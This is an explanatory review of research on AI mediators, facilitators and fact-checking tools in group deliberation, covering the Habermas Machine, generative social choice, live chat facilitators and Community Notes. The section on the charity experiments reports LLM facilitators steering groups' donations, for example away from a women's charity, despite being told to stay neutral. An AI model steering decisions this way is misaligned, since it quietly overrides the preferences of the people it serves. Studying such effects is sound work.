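To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Both statements were first drafts that hadn't gone through a round of critiques.

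The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly once the analysis controlled for it. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The paper's summary also lists "perceived fairness" as an advantage, but its results section reports no statistical difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

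Critiques improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked a text more just because they had worked on it, so another 50 groups wrote critiques and then judged two kinds of machine-written statement, one that used their critiques and one that did not. They preferred the statements that used the critiques.

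The study also measured whether members changed their own positions. Its index of group agreement is the gap between the percentages of members who agree and disagree with a position, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. After deliberation the index rose by about 8 points on average, roughly the change that would result if one person joined the majority in one of every five 3–2 groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

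Agreement did not change in 75 comparison groups whose members read and rated each other's written opinions but saw no group statement. These groups did not discuss anything either, so the result provides little evidence of how well the machine would do against a good conversation.

The most unusual finding is that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. Tessler and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured where it fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, which prompts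 critiques from the minority that pull the revision towards their views.

The final texts gave the minority extra weight, but members' opinions were more likely to shift towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

### The representative sample and later tests

Most participants came from an online research platform. To check the results on a more representative sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and used the machine on nine questions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally provides. Endorsement was similarly high, and group agreement rose again.

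Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could see whether opinion moved in one direction across the whole sample. They found some evidence of this for five of the nine:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
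| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. The shifts on prisons and asylum had the strongest statistical support.

When separate groups move the same way, good arguments may have persuaded people, or the model that wrote every group's statements may have steered them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreement, and found no significant relationship. This counts against a simple slant in the statements, but not strongly, because the estimated relationship was positive and the measure could miss a statement that took a middle position while presenting one side's reasons better.

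The team that built the machine also ran this replication. Other researchers have since studied the effects of having models take over more of the participants' work. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediators don't reduce the effort of taking part.

A test of simulated groups is a reason for caution about such representatives. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, replacing each member with an AI agent that started from that member's answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups had reached full consensus, depending on the scoring. In two matched comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often, and their consensus was unrelated to whether the answer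 was right.

Shao's test used a logic puzzle, which has a correct answer, unlike most political questions, and it did not involve the Habermas Machine. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. This may explain part of the gap between them, although a gap of similar size remained when Shao matched the groups on participation. The result matters more for *Habermolt*'s proposal than for the Habermas Machine, which predicts votes on a draft but goes back to real people for the next round.

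### Several statements instead of one

A single statement is a poor summary of a deeply divided group's opinions. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore use a model to write a slate, a short list of statements that represents the group's opinions in proportion to their support. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, normally assumes a fixed list of options. Here the options are all the statements anyone could write, and the system explores them by sending a model two kinds of query.

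A **discriminative query** asks how well a given statement would represent a given person. The answer is a number, uᵢ(α), where i is the person and α is the statement.

A **generative query** produces a new statement that suits part of a group. Given a group S and a number r, it returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among the members of S is as high as possible. If S has 100 people and r is 20, the goal is a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly. If r is 100, the statement has to satisfy even the least happy person.

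To write five statements for 100 people, the process first searches for the statement that best suits some group of 20. It adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. After five rounds, the five statements cover all 100 people.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. The condition requires a way to assign people to statements in blocs of n/k (give or take rounding) that leaves no group with a certain kind of complaint. Write ω(i) for the statement assigned to person i. A group S has a valid complaint if there is some statement α, on the slate or not, and some score θ such that:

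- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, so all of them would be satisfied with α
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S, so none of them is as satisfied with what they got

Suppose such a group existed, and consider the first round in which the process set aside one of its members. Until then the whole group was available, so the model could have returned α, which at least n/k people scored θ or higher. Everyone set aside in that round must therefore have scored the returned statement θ or higher. That includes the group's member, which contradicts the complaint.

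The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could have written, so nobody can show that it fails by proposing a better one. But it is weaker than the word "representation" may suggest, because only one member of a deserving group has to reach the score θ. In the example, the other 19 members may fall short, and a group of 15 people has no claim.

### How accurate the model has to be

The proof assumes that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested the discriminative query on 100 US residents who had written about abortion and rated five statements from 0 to 6. The model received each person's answers and four of their ratings, then predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

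The generative query was harder. The model wrote good statements for people who already had similar views but was bad at finding such people in a larger group, so Fish and colleagues used clustering software for that.

They also ran the whole process on the abortion survey and showed the resulting five statements to a new sample of 100 people. Each person rated the statement matched to them, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one person chose a level below "well". These ratings are the best evidence for the method because they come from people rather than a model. They show that five statements can cover most opinions on abortion. The method doesn't require people on opposite sides to agree about anything, and the ratings don't show that they did.

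Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, the sequel, work out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that a view held by 90% of people gets about 90% of the words. Four numbers describe the errors:

- **β** is the largest error in predicting how a person would score a statement.
- **δ** is how far the generative query can fall short on people's scores.
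- **γ** is the share of the best possible support that its statements are sure to get, where 1 is perfect.
- **μ** measures how far the model searches only among statements shorter than the limit, where 1 means that it uses the full length.

With these errors, the process can still rule out complaints from groups that are 1/(γμ) times as large as before and whose members all fall more than 2β + δ points short. Suppose predictions are never off by more than one point, statements always get at least 80% of the best possible support, and there are no other errors. The guarantee then covers groups that are at least 25% larger than before and whose members all fall more than two points short. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can lower the 2β + δ threshold.

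β is the largest error, so the average error of 0.93 can't be used as β, even though it is close to the value in that example. If the model can misjudge even one person by three points on a seven-point scale, 2β is 6, which is the full width of the scale, and the guarantee rules nothing out. Real errors are rarely so unfavourable all at once, and in simulations the process did much better than the worst case. The mathematics is therefore a good reason to prefer this procedure to a single prompt, but it can't prove that a particular slate is fair.

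Boehmer and colleagues also built a working version, PROSE, using the model GPT-4o. They ran it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They then tested alternative statements against each slate to look for groups with a valid complaint. Between 5% and 19% of the alternatives revealed such a group, compared with 13% to 65% when they simply asked GPT-4o for a proportional slate.

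GPT-4o also scored these slates, using a different prompt from the one inside PROSE, and no person rated them. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two prompts' scores correlate only weakly, which helps to show that the evaluation did not simply repeat PROSE's own scoring. But both prompts are meant to predict the same people's preferences, so the weak correlation also means that at least one of them is inaccurate.

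The generative query also has to take in everyone's opinions, which can make it too long. Fish and colleagues show that a random sample can be enough, and that its size need not grow with the population if opinions have some structure. In their example, opinions vary along three dimensions, such as religious to secular. For a slate of five statements, their formula gives a sample of about 12,000 people times an unspecified constant. Sampling would therefore help a national consultation more than a town meeting, and the sample's opinions would still be far more text than GPT-4o could read at once.

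### Does optimising for approval replace argument?

The main objection to the Habermas Machine is that it does not produce deliberation. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) call the process "deliberation without citizens". Group members never give each other reasons or answer each other's objections. If someone changes position, Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue, the cause is a calculation of what participants will find acceptable, not a peer's argument.

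Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object to treating agreement as the purpose of discussion. On their reading, Habermas meant that people must be open to agreement for a discussion to work, not that the discussion should aim to produce it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar criticism from another scholar, Volpe. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think politics should bring conflicts into the open through parties, trade unions and social movements, all of which disappear when individuals send private comments to a machine.

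Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that a human group can conclude that its differences are irreconcilable, whereas the machine counts as working only if it produces an agreement. A language model also generated the questions in the experiments, and the designers removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández accepts that the tool doesn't require this, since participants could choose their own topics.

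Some of the criticism is overstated. Participants write opinions and critiques as well as ranking statements, although Oleart and Palomo Hernández write that they only rank. The 2024 version of the machine combines rankings with the Schulze method, which doesn't add up people's satisfaction. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, but bases this on a 2022 predecessor that chose the statement with the highest average predicted approval.

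The developers' later paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, offers three answers: the aggregation rule is open to inspection, an organiser can adjust it to suit a different idea of fairness, and people approve or reject the result.

**Transparent aggregation.** Anyone can check a Schulze count by hand, as in the example above, but not the reward model's predictions that serve as ballots in the simulated election. The developers say that no model is likely to predict preferences perfectly, and that errors may be larger for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, which would answer much of this concern, but the 2024 experiments did not include this step. The Schulze rule also doesn't affect which drafts the model writes, and the system did nothing to make them diverse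 beyond removing exact duplicates.

An organiser could replace the Schulze method with a rule that gives dissenters more weight. The developers of the 2022 predecessor tried a rule that depends only on the least satisfied member and, according to Palomo Hernández, argued that the results would be similar. If so, the choice of rule may matter less than the choice of drafts. In 2024, the voting rule stayed the same, and the extra weight for minorities came from the critiques. That finding supports the machine's fairness, but it also supports the critics, because people's objections to a text were what helped the minority.

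When asked which text best expressed their current view, participants chose the final group statement over their own original opinion in two thirds of rounds. They could also give statements low ratings, so their agreement was not just predicted. However, a vote among drafts always produces a winner, and the last vote offered two statements with no option to reject both. The developers reply that a statement can include both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on, but the procedure doesn't require this.

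The experiments also bear on whether calculation replaced argument. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged similarly in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The human mediator wrote without any predicted rankings, so the algorithm can't fully explain the convergence. In both cases, a mediator read everyone's reasons and wrote one text. Critics can still object that members were responding to the text and not to each other, which fits the finding that comparison groups did not move closer after reading other people's reasons directly.

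The claim that the machine hides conflict has clearer support, though the problem is how people might use its output. In the set where unanimity rose to 38.6%, more than 60% of groups were still divided after producing a shared statement. Members reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds. An official who received only the statement could easily think the dispute was over. Publishing the members' positions alongside it would prevent that mistake, as would a slate with separate statements for opposing views.

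Neither remedy would restore what people may gain from meeting. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a CACM blog post, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect those they disagreed with. Without that measurement, he argues, it is hard to tell democratic engagement from an "illusion of consensus". The developers agree that private mediation may lose trust and empathy, and they consider it an open question whether a good proposal needs them. Settling that question would take an experiment that assigns some groups to the machine and others to a well-run live discussion, then tracks how members treat each other and whether they stand by the result.

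The developers also want to use the machine with much larger groups than the groups of five they tested. They warn that optimising a statement for the approval of thousands might make it short and bland, so they propose working in layers. 1,000 residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and residents could inspect the statement at each level. But a view held by one person at every table would have 100 supporters and still be a small minority in each of the 100 first-round elections.

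The machine also relies on members to describe their opinions sincerely. Participants in an experiment have little to gain by doing otherwise, but if a statement could influence a law, someone might exaggerate an opinion to pull the compromise towards it. The Schulze method limits what a voter gains by overstating a preference, but it doesn't protect against an exaggerated essay, because the model reads the essay before anyone votes.

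## AI facilitators in live group discussion

A live AI facilitator joins a group's conversation, usually a text chat, and tries to improve it while people are still making up their minds. People who use the Habermas Machine, by contrast, write to a mediator and never talk to each other. The live facilitator does some of a good chairperson's work by inviting quiet members to speak, summarising the discussion, questioning agreement that comes too quickly and raising views that nobody has mentioned.

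AI facilitators are appealing partly because human facilitators are expensive, and most small meetings go without one. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) looked up 316 American meeting facilitators and found that they typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day.

### Choosing when to speak

A program that summarises a finished discussion only has to work out what to write. A live facilitator must also choose when to write and to whom. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a system that works as follows:

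1. It checks the chat for new messages every ten seconds.
2. When it finds one, a language model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a "devil's advocate" message in favour of another option. A long silence from one member raises the score for a nudge. Quick agreement without objections raises the score for a devil's advocate.
3. If the highest score is above 70, the model writes that message. Otherwise it stays silent.
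4. If someone posts in the meantime, the system discards the draft and starts again.

Córdova and colleagues tested the system on a hidden profile task, in which each member of a group knows something the others don't and the group can find the best option only by combining what they know. They had 138 groups of three choose among three candidates for a university job. For each candidate, each member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The facilitator saw none of the ratings, so it couldn't give the group the answer.

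Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. With one, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

Better information sharing may not explain the whole gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Groups that received private messages revealed only slightly more private facts about the best candidate than unassisted groups (an average of 1.9, compared with 1.7). Some of their extra successes may have come from persuading the last member who disagreed.

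In an earlier experiment, Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. An AI facilitator that posted every 90 seconds got people to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about trained ones.

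Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. In the city experiment, everyone's information made the same wrong city look best, so groups began with a shared mistake. In the hiring experiment, each member's information favoured a different candidate, which gave them a reason to share what they knew. But Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model and let it choose when to intervene, and the two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

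### The charity-allocation experiments

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, had groups of three divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities, a task that resembles setting a public budget. There were 879 participants, though about 3% of people took part twice.

Each group completed three rounds, each with three different charities. Members first divided a budget privately, then chatted for up to five minutes, then divided it privately again. The average of their final answers became the group's allocation. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the $7,200 went, and participants knew this.

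The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared three small, fast models with the same short instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 225 groups, used only Gemini. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mostly summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for six common problems, such as one person dominating or people agreeing without giving reasons.

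Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two members' shares for the same charity. D_e is the average squared difference between any two shares in the group, whichever charities they are for. The researchers then converted α to a score from 0 to 100:

score = (300α + 100) / 4

Suppose the three members divide the money 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 60/20/20. D_o is about 133 and D_e is 450, so α is about 0.70 and the score is 78. If all three chose 50/30/20, the score would be 100.

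The formula can give a low score to a group whose members all choose nearly even splits. Members who chose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 would score 0, although their allocations are within a percentage point of each other, because D_e is also tiny. This probably doesn't explain the main result, since simpler measures of the distance between members' allocations also showed no clear advantage for facilitation.

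These are the averages from the second experiment:

| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
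| Inequality (variance in members' messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "Felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Discussion brought people closer together in all three conditions, and neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference. The median group without a facilitator finished with a perfect score, which left little room for improvement. Everyone had the same information about the charities, and the payment rule rewarded agreement. The problem-spotting facilitator diagnosed hasty or unexplained agreement 636 times, more than any other problem, so many groups may already have been agreeing too easily.

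The null result therefore applies only to short, friendly discussions with little to argue about. Parisi and colleagues chose models that could respond quickly in a live chat and did not use their slower reasoning modes. They also did not compare the models with human facilitators, reasoning that hardly anyone hires a facilitator for a five-minute meeting. A larger model might do better in an hour-long dispute, but these experiments did not test this.

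### Steering without more agreement

The facilitators affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. Each round had three charities, so the average share was a third of the budget, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. In the first experiment, groups facilitated by Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than unassisted groups did.

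This is steering, even though Parisi and colleagues had told the facilitators in the second experiment to stay neutral and not to suggest allocations. The researchers think it happened because the facilitators repeated allocations that participants had proposed. Restating one person's unusual allocation in a summary can make it look like the natural starting point.

One transcript from the first experiment shows how this might work. A participant called Bear had divided the money 40/40/20 between two animal charities and one for orphans. Another, Alligator, had given the orphans nothing but offered to change. After the facilitator restated both proposals, Bear said that 50/50/0 would be fine too. The facilitator soon asked whether everyone was comfortable with 50/50/0 or someone wanted to argue for "a smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Perhaps the group would have settled on 50/50/0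 anyway, since all three members preferred the animal charities.

Repetition doesn't explain why the women's charity lost money under both facilitators, because unusual proposals can be high or low, and repeating them could push an allocation either way. Parisi and colleagues also chose their sample size without this analysis in mind. With nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would appear by chance, but the result for the women's charity is strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. There is also no correct allocation, so nobody can say that the money went to the wrong place.

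Measures of agreement or satisfaction would not have revealed the shift, which showed up only when the researchers compared many groups with and without a facilitator. A city council using one facilitator for one meeting could not make that comparison. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a partial remedy for written summaries. The text would be regenerated without a particular contribution to see which clauses depended on it, and each participant could challenge up to three clauses per round. Nobody in the charity experiments had these tools, and the paper does not test them. They could expose a summary that misrepresents someone, but they would not flag an accurate restatement of an unusual proposal.

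### Feeling included and speaking more

Participants in the second experiment preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because the balance of participation hardly changed. Members of an unassisted group sent an average of five messages each and typically differed from that average by about 1.5 messages. Neither facilitator noticeably reduced that difference. Córdova and colleagues, who counted words instead of messages, also found that participation was about as unequal with AI as without it.

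The summarising facilitator also wrote more than all three people combined, and people sent one fewer message than they did without it. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote 100. Participants still preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Haiku, which wrote much less.

The word "illusion" overstates the evidence, though. After each round, participants rated how heard and understood they had felt, and the average was slightly lower with a facilitator. The claims about inclusion come from written comments by people who preferred facilitation. Even these people mentioned inclusion less often than the summarising facilitator's recaps or the problem-spotting facilitator's questions, depending on which facilitator they liked. Inclusion was the most common reason only when the comments about both facilitators are combined. The paper's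 abstract also says that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but the published survey has no question about trust.

Message counts also miss some forms of inclusion. A person who speaks only once may have more influence than her share of messages suggests if the facilitator repeats her point. To measure that influence, researchers would need to track whether other members took up her point and whether it changed the decision.

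### Raising views that nobody in the room holds

Drawing out quiet members doesn't help if everyone in the group thinks alike. Such groups often become more extreme after talking, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. One cause is that when most members lean towards a policy, they mostly hear reasons for it. Another is social pressure to match the group's apparent norm.

Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, tested whether an AI could counteract this by speaking for people who were absent. They used a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people about climate policy. Software grouped similar respondents, and a language model wrote a profile, or persona, for each group. During a discussion, the AI looked for a persona whose views nobody had expressed. It posted a card describing the persona and made counterarguments from that perspective, using evidence from a prepared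 collection of documents.

The researchers compared this AI with one that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Four groups of four students each discussed two topics, home energy rules and offshore wind, with a different kind of AI for each. The chat paused every two and a half minutes for the AI's message.

Most groups' average opinion became more moderate with the AI that raised missing views. With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. Participants thought that raising missing views helped them more to understand other opinions, while the common-ground AI was better at finding agreement. Neither was better at promoting respect or empathy.

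Sixteen master's students are far too few to settle the matter, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The study also had no discussions without AI, so groups with the common-ground AI might have become just as extreme without it. In that case, the AI would have failed to prevent polarisation but not caused it.

An AI that raises missing views also steers the discussion by design, since it argues against whatever the group seems to favour. That may be useful in a one-sided group, but a group can lean one way because the evidence supports that view. The organiser has to decide which views are worth including, and the model then chooses among them. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be biased in how it selects and imitates personas, although outsiders can check the personas against the national survey they are based on.

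DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects to replacing real people with simulations. In its July report, *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) point to the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, where members heard from people whose lives the law had affected. They find it hard to imagine generated testimony having the same effect. But they would welcome an AI that points out a perspective the group has overlooked, and accept using simulated personas to test recommendations late in the process. An organiser could follow this advice by using AI to identify missing views and then inviting people who hold them.

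### Public acceptance

AI facilitators may deter some people from joining a discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found an "AI penalty" in a survey experiment. Respondents were less willing to take part in deliberation that used AI than in deliberation run by humans, and they expected its quality to be lower. People who were more interested in politics, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were more willing to take part in deliberation generally.

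This finding could be compatible with the charity experiments, despite the apparent conflict. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch compared AI with human-run deliberation, while Parisi and colleagues compared it with having no facilitator, and a person could easily prefer a human to an AI and an AI to nobody. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also note that most people have no experience of AI in deliberation when asked to join. Parisi's participants had just tried it, and they had volunteered for paid online research, so they may have been unusually comfortable with the technology.

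When organisers recruit a citizens' assembly, people's first impressions of AI facilitation matter more than the opinions of past participants. If people who distrust AI decline the invitation, the assembly becomes less representative before discussion begins. Chwalisz and colleagues compare this to electronic voting, which works technically but has struggled to win trust.

Participants may care who can see the AI's messages. In the hiring experiment, they rated the facilitator that wrote to the whole group higher on all eight questions about its usefulness, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Some who received private messages disliked that everyone got different ones. Private messages could spare a quiet person embarrassment, but they hide what the AI tells each member from the rest of the group.

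### Building or weakening the ability to deliberate

Chwalisz and colleagues argue that a deliberation should be judged partly by what its participants can do afterwards. They list seven abilities that it exercises, which they call "deliberative muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. In their view, a tool builds an ability if people still have it when the tool is taken away, and replaces it if they are left less able. An abacus builds ability because people who learn arithmetic on one can still calculate without it.

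By this standard, AI translation and transcription take almost no useful practice away from participants, because people don't come to an assembly to practise taking notes. An AI-drafted summary takes away more, but participants can still question and rewrite it. If AI interprets or runs the discussion, participants don't get to practise doing so themselves. A group can also become dependent on a human facilitator who does everything for it, so Chwalisz and colleagues want both human and AI facilitators to step back as the group learns to run its own discussions.

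They give examples of tools that may build ability:

- In Japan, an app called Cartographer questions assembly members about their own views before they talk in small groups, which gives less confident people time to form a position.
- In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, members received AI summaries in their own language, which facilitators had checked.
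- Private prompts can help inexperienced facilitators notice who hasn't spoken.

Facilitators told Córdova and colleagues that participants lose energy when AI takes over grouping their ideas. A platform from Stanford University gives everyone equal speaking time, but one facilitator warned that applying such a rule rigidly could make some people anxious or silence them. There is evidence that individuals who rely on AI for reading and mathematics do worse once they lose it, and Córdova and colleagues worry that groups could similarly lose the ability to organise themselves.

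This evidence consists mostly of practitioners' experience and inference from other fields. Chwalisz and colleagues say they often have to reason about a tool's likely effects because nobody has measured them. One of the writers runs Dembrane, whose software the Luxembourg assembly used. A developer of Cartographer warns that such a tool can become "ventriloquism with good UX" if people accept its wording as their own thoughts.

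A Finnish experiment from spring 2026 could provide firmer evidence. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes a study in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether participants used AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helped to combine their views. They measure changes in knowledge, attitudes and trust, which could show whether AI does more harm at one stage than the other. The abstract gives no results.

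The charity experiments include a small version of the removal test. In the second experiment, each group did two rounds with an AI facilitator and one without, in random order. Groups whose round without a facilitator came last finished that round with an average agreement score of 97.6, against 93.7 for groups that did it first. Groups could therefore still agree after losing the facilitator, though practice at the task may have hidden some harm. Two five-minute discussions with an AI are also too little exposure to reveal a lasting dependence, and the score measures agreement, not how well people listened or reasoned.

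## AI tools for checking public claims

Even careful deliberation can lead a group to a bad decision if the group relies on false claims. A language model can write a plausible false claim in seconds, while a person checking it has to find the original source, read it and work out whether it supports the claim. Language models can also do some of this checking. The largest example in use is Community Notes on the social network X, where AI now writes many of the corrections and people vote on which ones appear.

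### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority vote would favour whichever political camp had more raters. X instead uses bridging, and models each rating as the sum of four parts:

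predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here u is the rater and n is the note. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

- **μ**, the global mean, is how favourably people rate notes in general.
- **i_u**, the rater intercept, is how generous this rater is.
- **f_u × f_n**, the rater factor times the note factor, is how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. It is positive when both numbers have the same sign.
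- **i_n**, the note intercept, is the helpfulness that the other three parts can't explain.

The algorithm searches for the numbers that best predict the actual ratings. The main division it finds among raters closely follows the left-right political divide, even though the algorithm has no data on how they vote in elections.

The algorithm also penalises large numbers, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for the two intercepts and 0.03 for the two factors. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's helpfulness. If only one side likes a note, the factors account for most of the pattern in its ratings. The note's intercept is high only when people at both ends of the scale approve.

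Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (f_u = +1) judge two notes. The global mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and the penalties are left out.

| Note | Average on the left | Average on the right | Overall average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

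For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the right, which matches the ratings. No viewpoint term is needed for note B, so its intercept must equal the full amount above the global mean.

A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear in public, a threshold that *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) also reports. X would therefore display B and hold back A, although A has the higher average. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the note factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which A's does not. Notes with an intercept of −0.08 or lower are labelled "not helpful", and notes in between "need more ratings". These are the rules of the core model, which X combines with other scoring models.

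Polis has a similar purpose but sorts people into separate groups, while Community Notes places them along a line. Both measure agreement rather than truth. A note can pass even if it repeats a mistake that both camps share, and an accurate note can fail because one camp rejects a fact in it.

Organised groups can try to influence which notes are rated helpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another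 one urged subscribers to rate notes.

### Effects on sharing, and the delay

People share a post less once a community note appears on it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two independent estimates of this effect. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete such posts.

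These percentages apply only to sharing after the note arrives. A May 2026 study in *Nature Communications* followed 237,180 posts with notes and their reposts. It found that notes "often appear too late to intervene in the early (and most viral) stage" (quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026). If a post has already received 90% of its reposts when the note appears, halving the remainder prevents only 5% of the total. Musk has promised that X will message people who interacted with a post that later gets a note, which could reach some early readers.

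Most notes never appear. Among human-written notes that had either received ten ratings or reached a verdict, Miller and colleagues found that 10.4% became "helpful" and 9.0% "not helpful". The system is short of raters as well as writers, since a note effectively needs ten ratings to qualify and 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer.

### AI note-writers since 2025

In September 2025, X let outside developers connect AI writers to Community Notes. These writers receive lists of posts that users have asked about, propose notes and face the same human vote as everyone else. A new AI writer has to pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes, which cover working links, abusive language and opinionated wording. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

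hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all rated notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. When X calculates the hit rate, it excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching "helpful" status each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the Community Writer, the largest AI writer, so they are evaluating their own product. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed. When it and another writer both covered a post, it was first 60% of the time.

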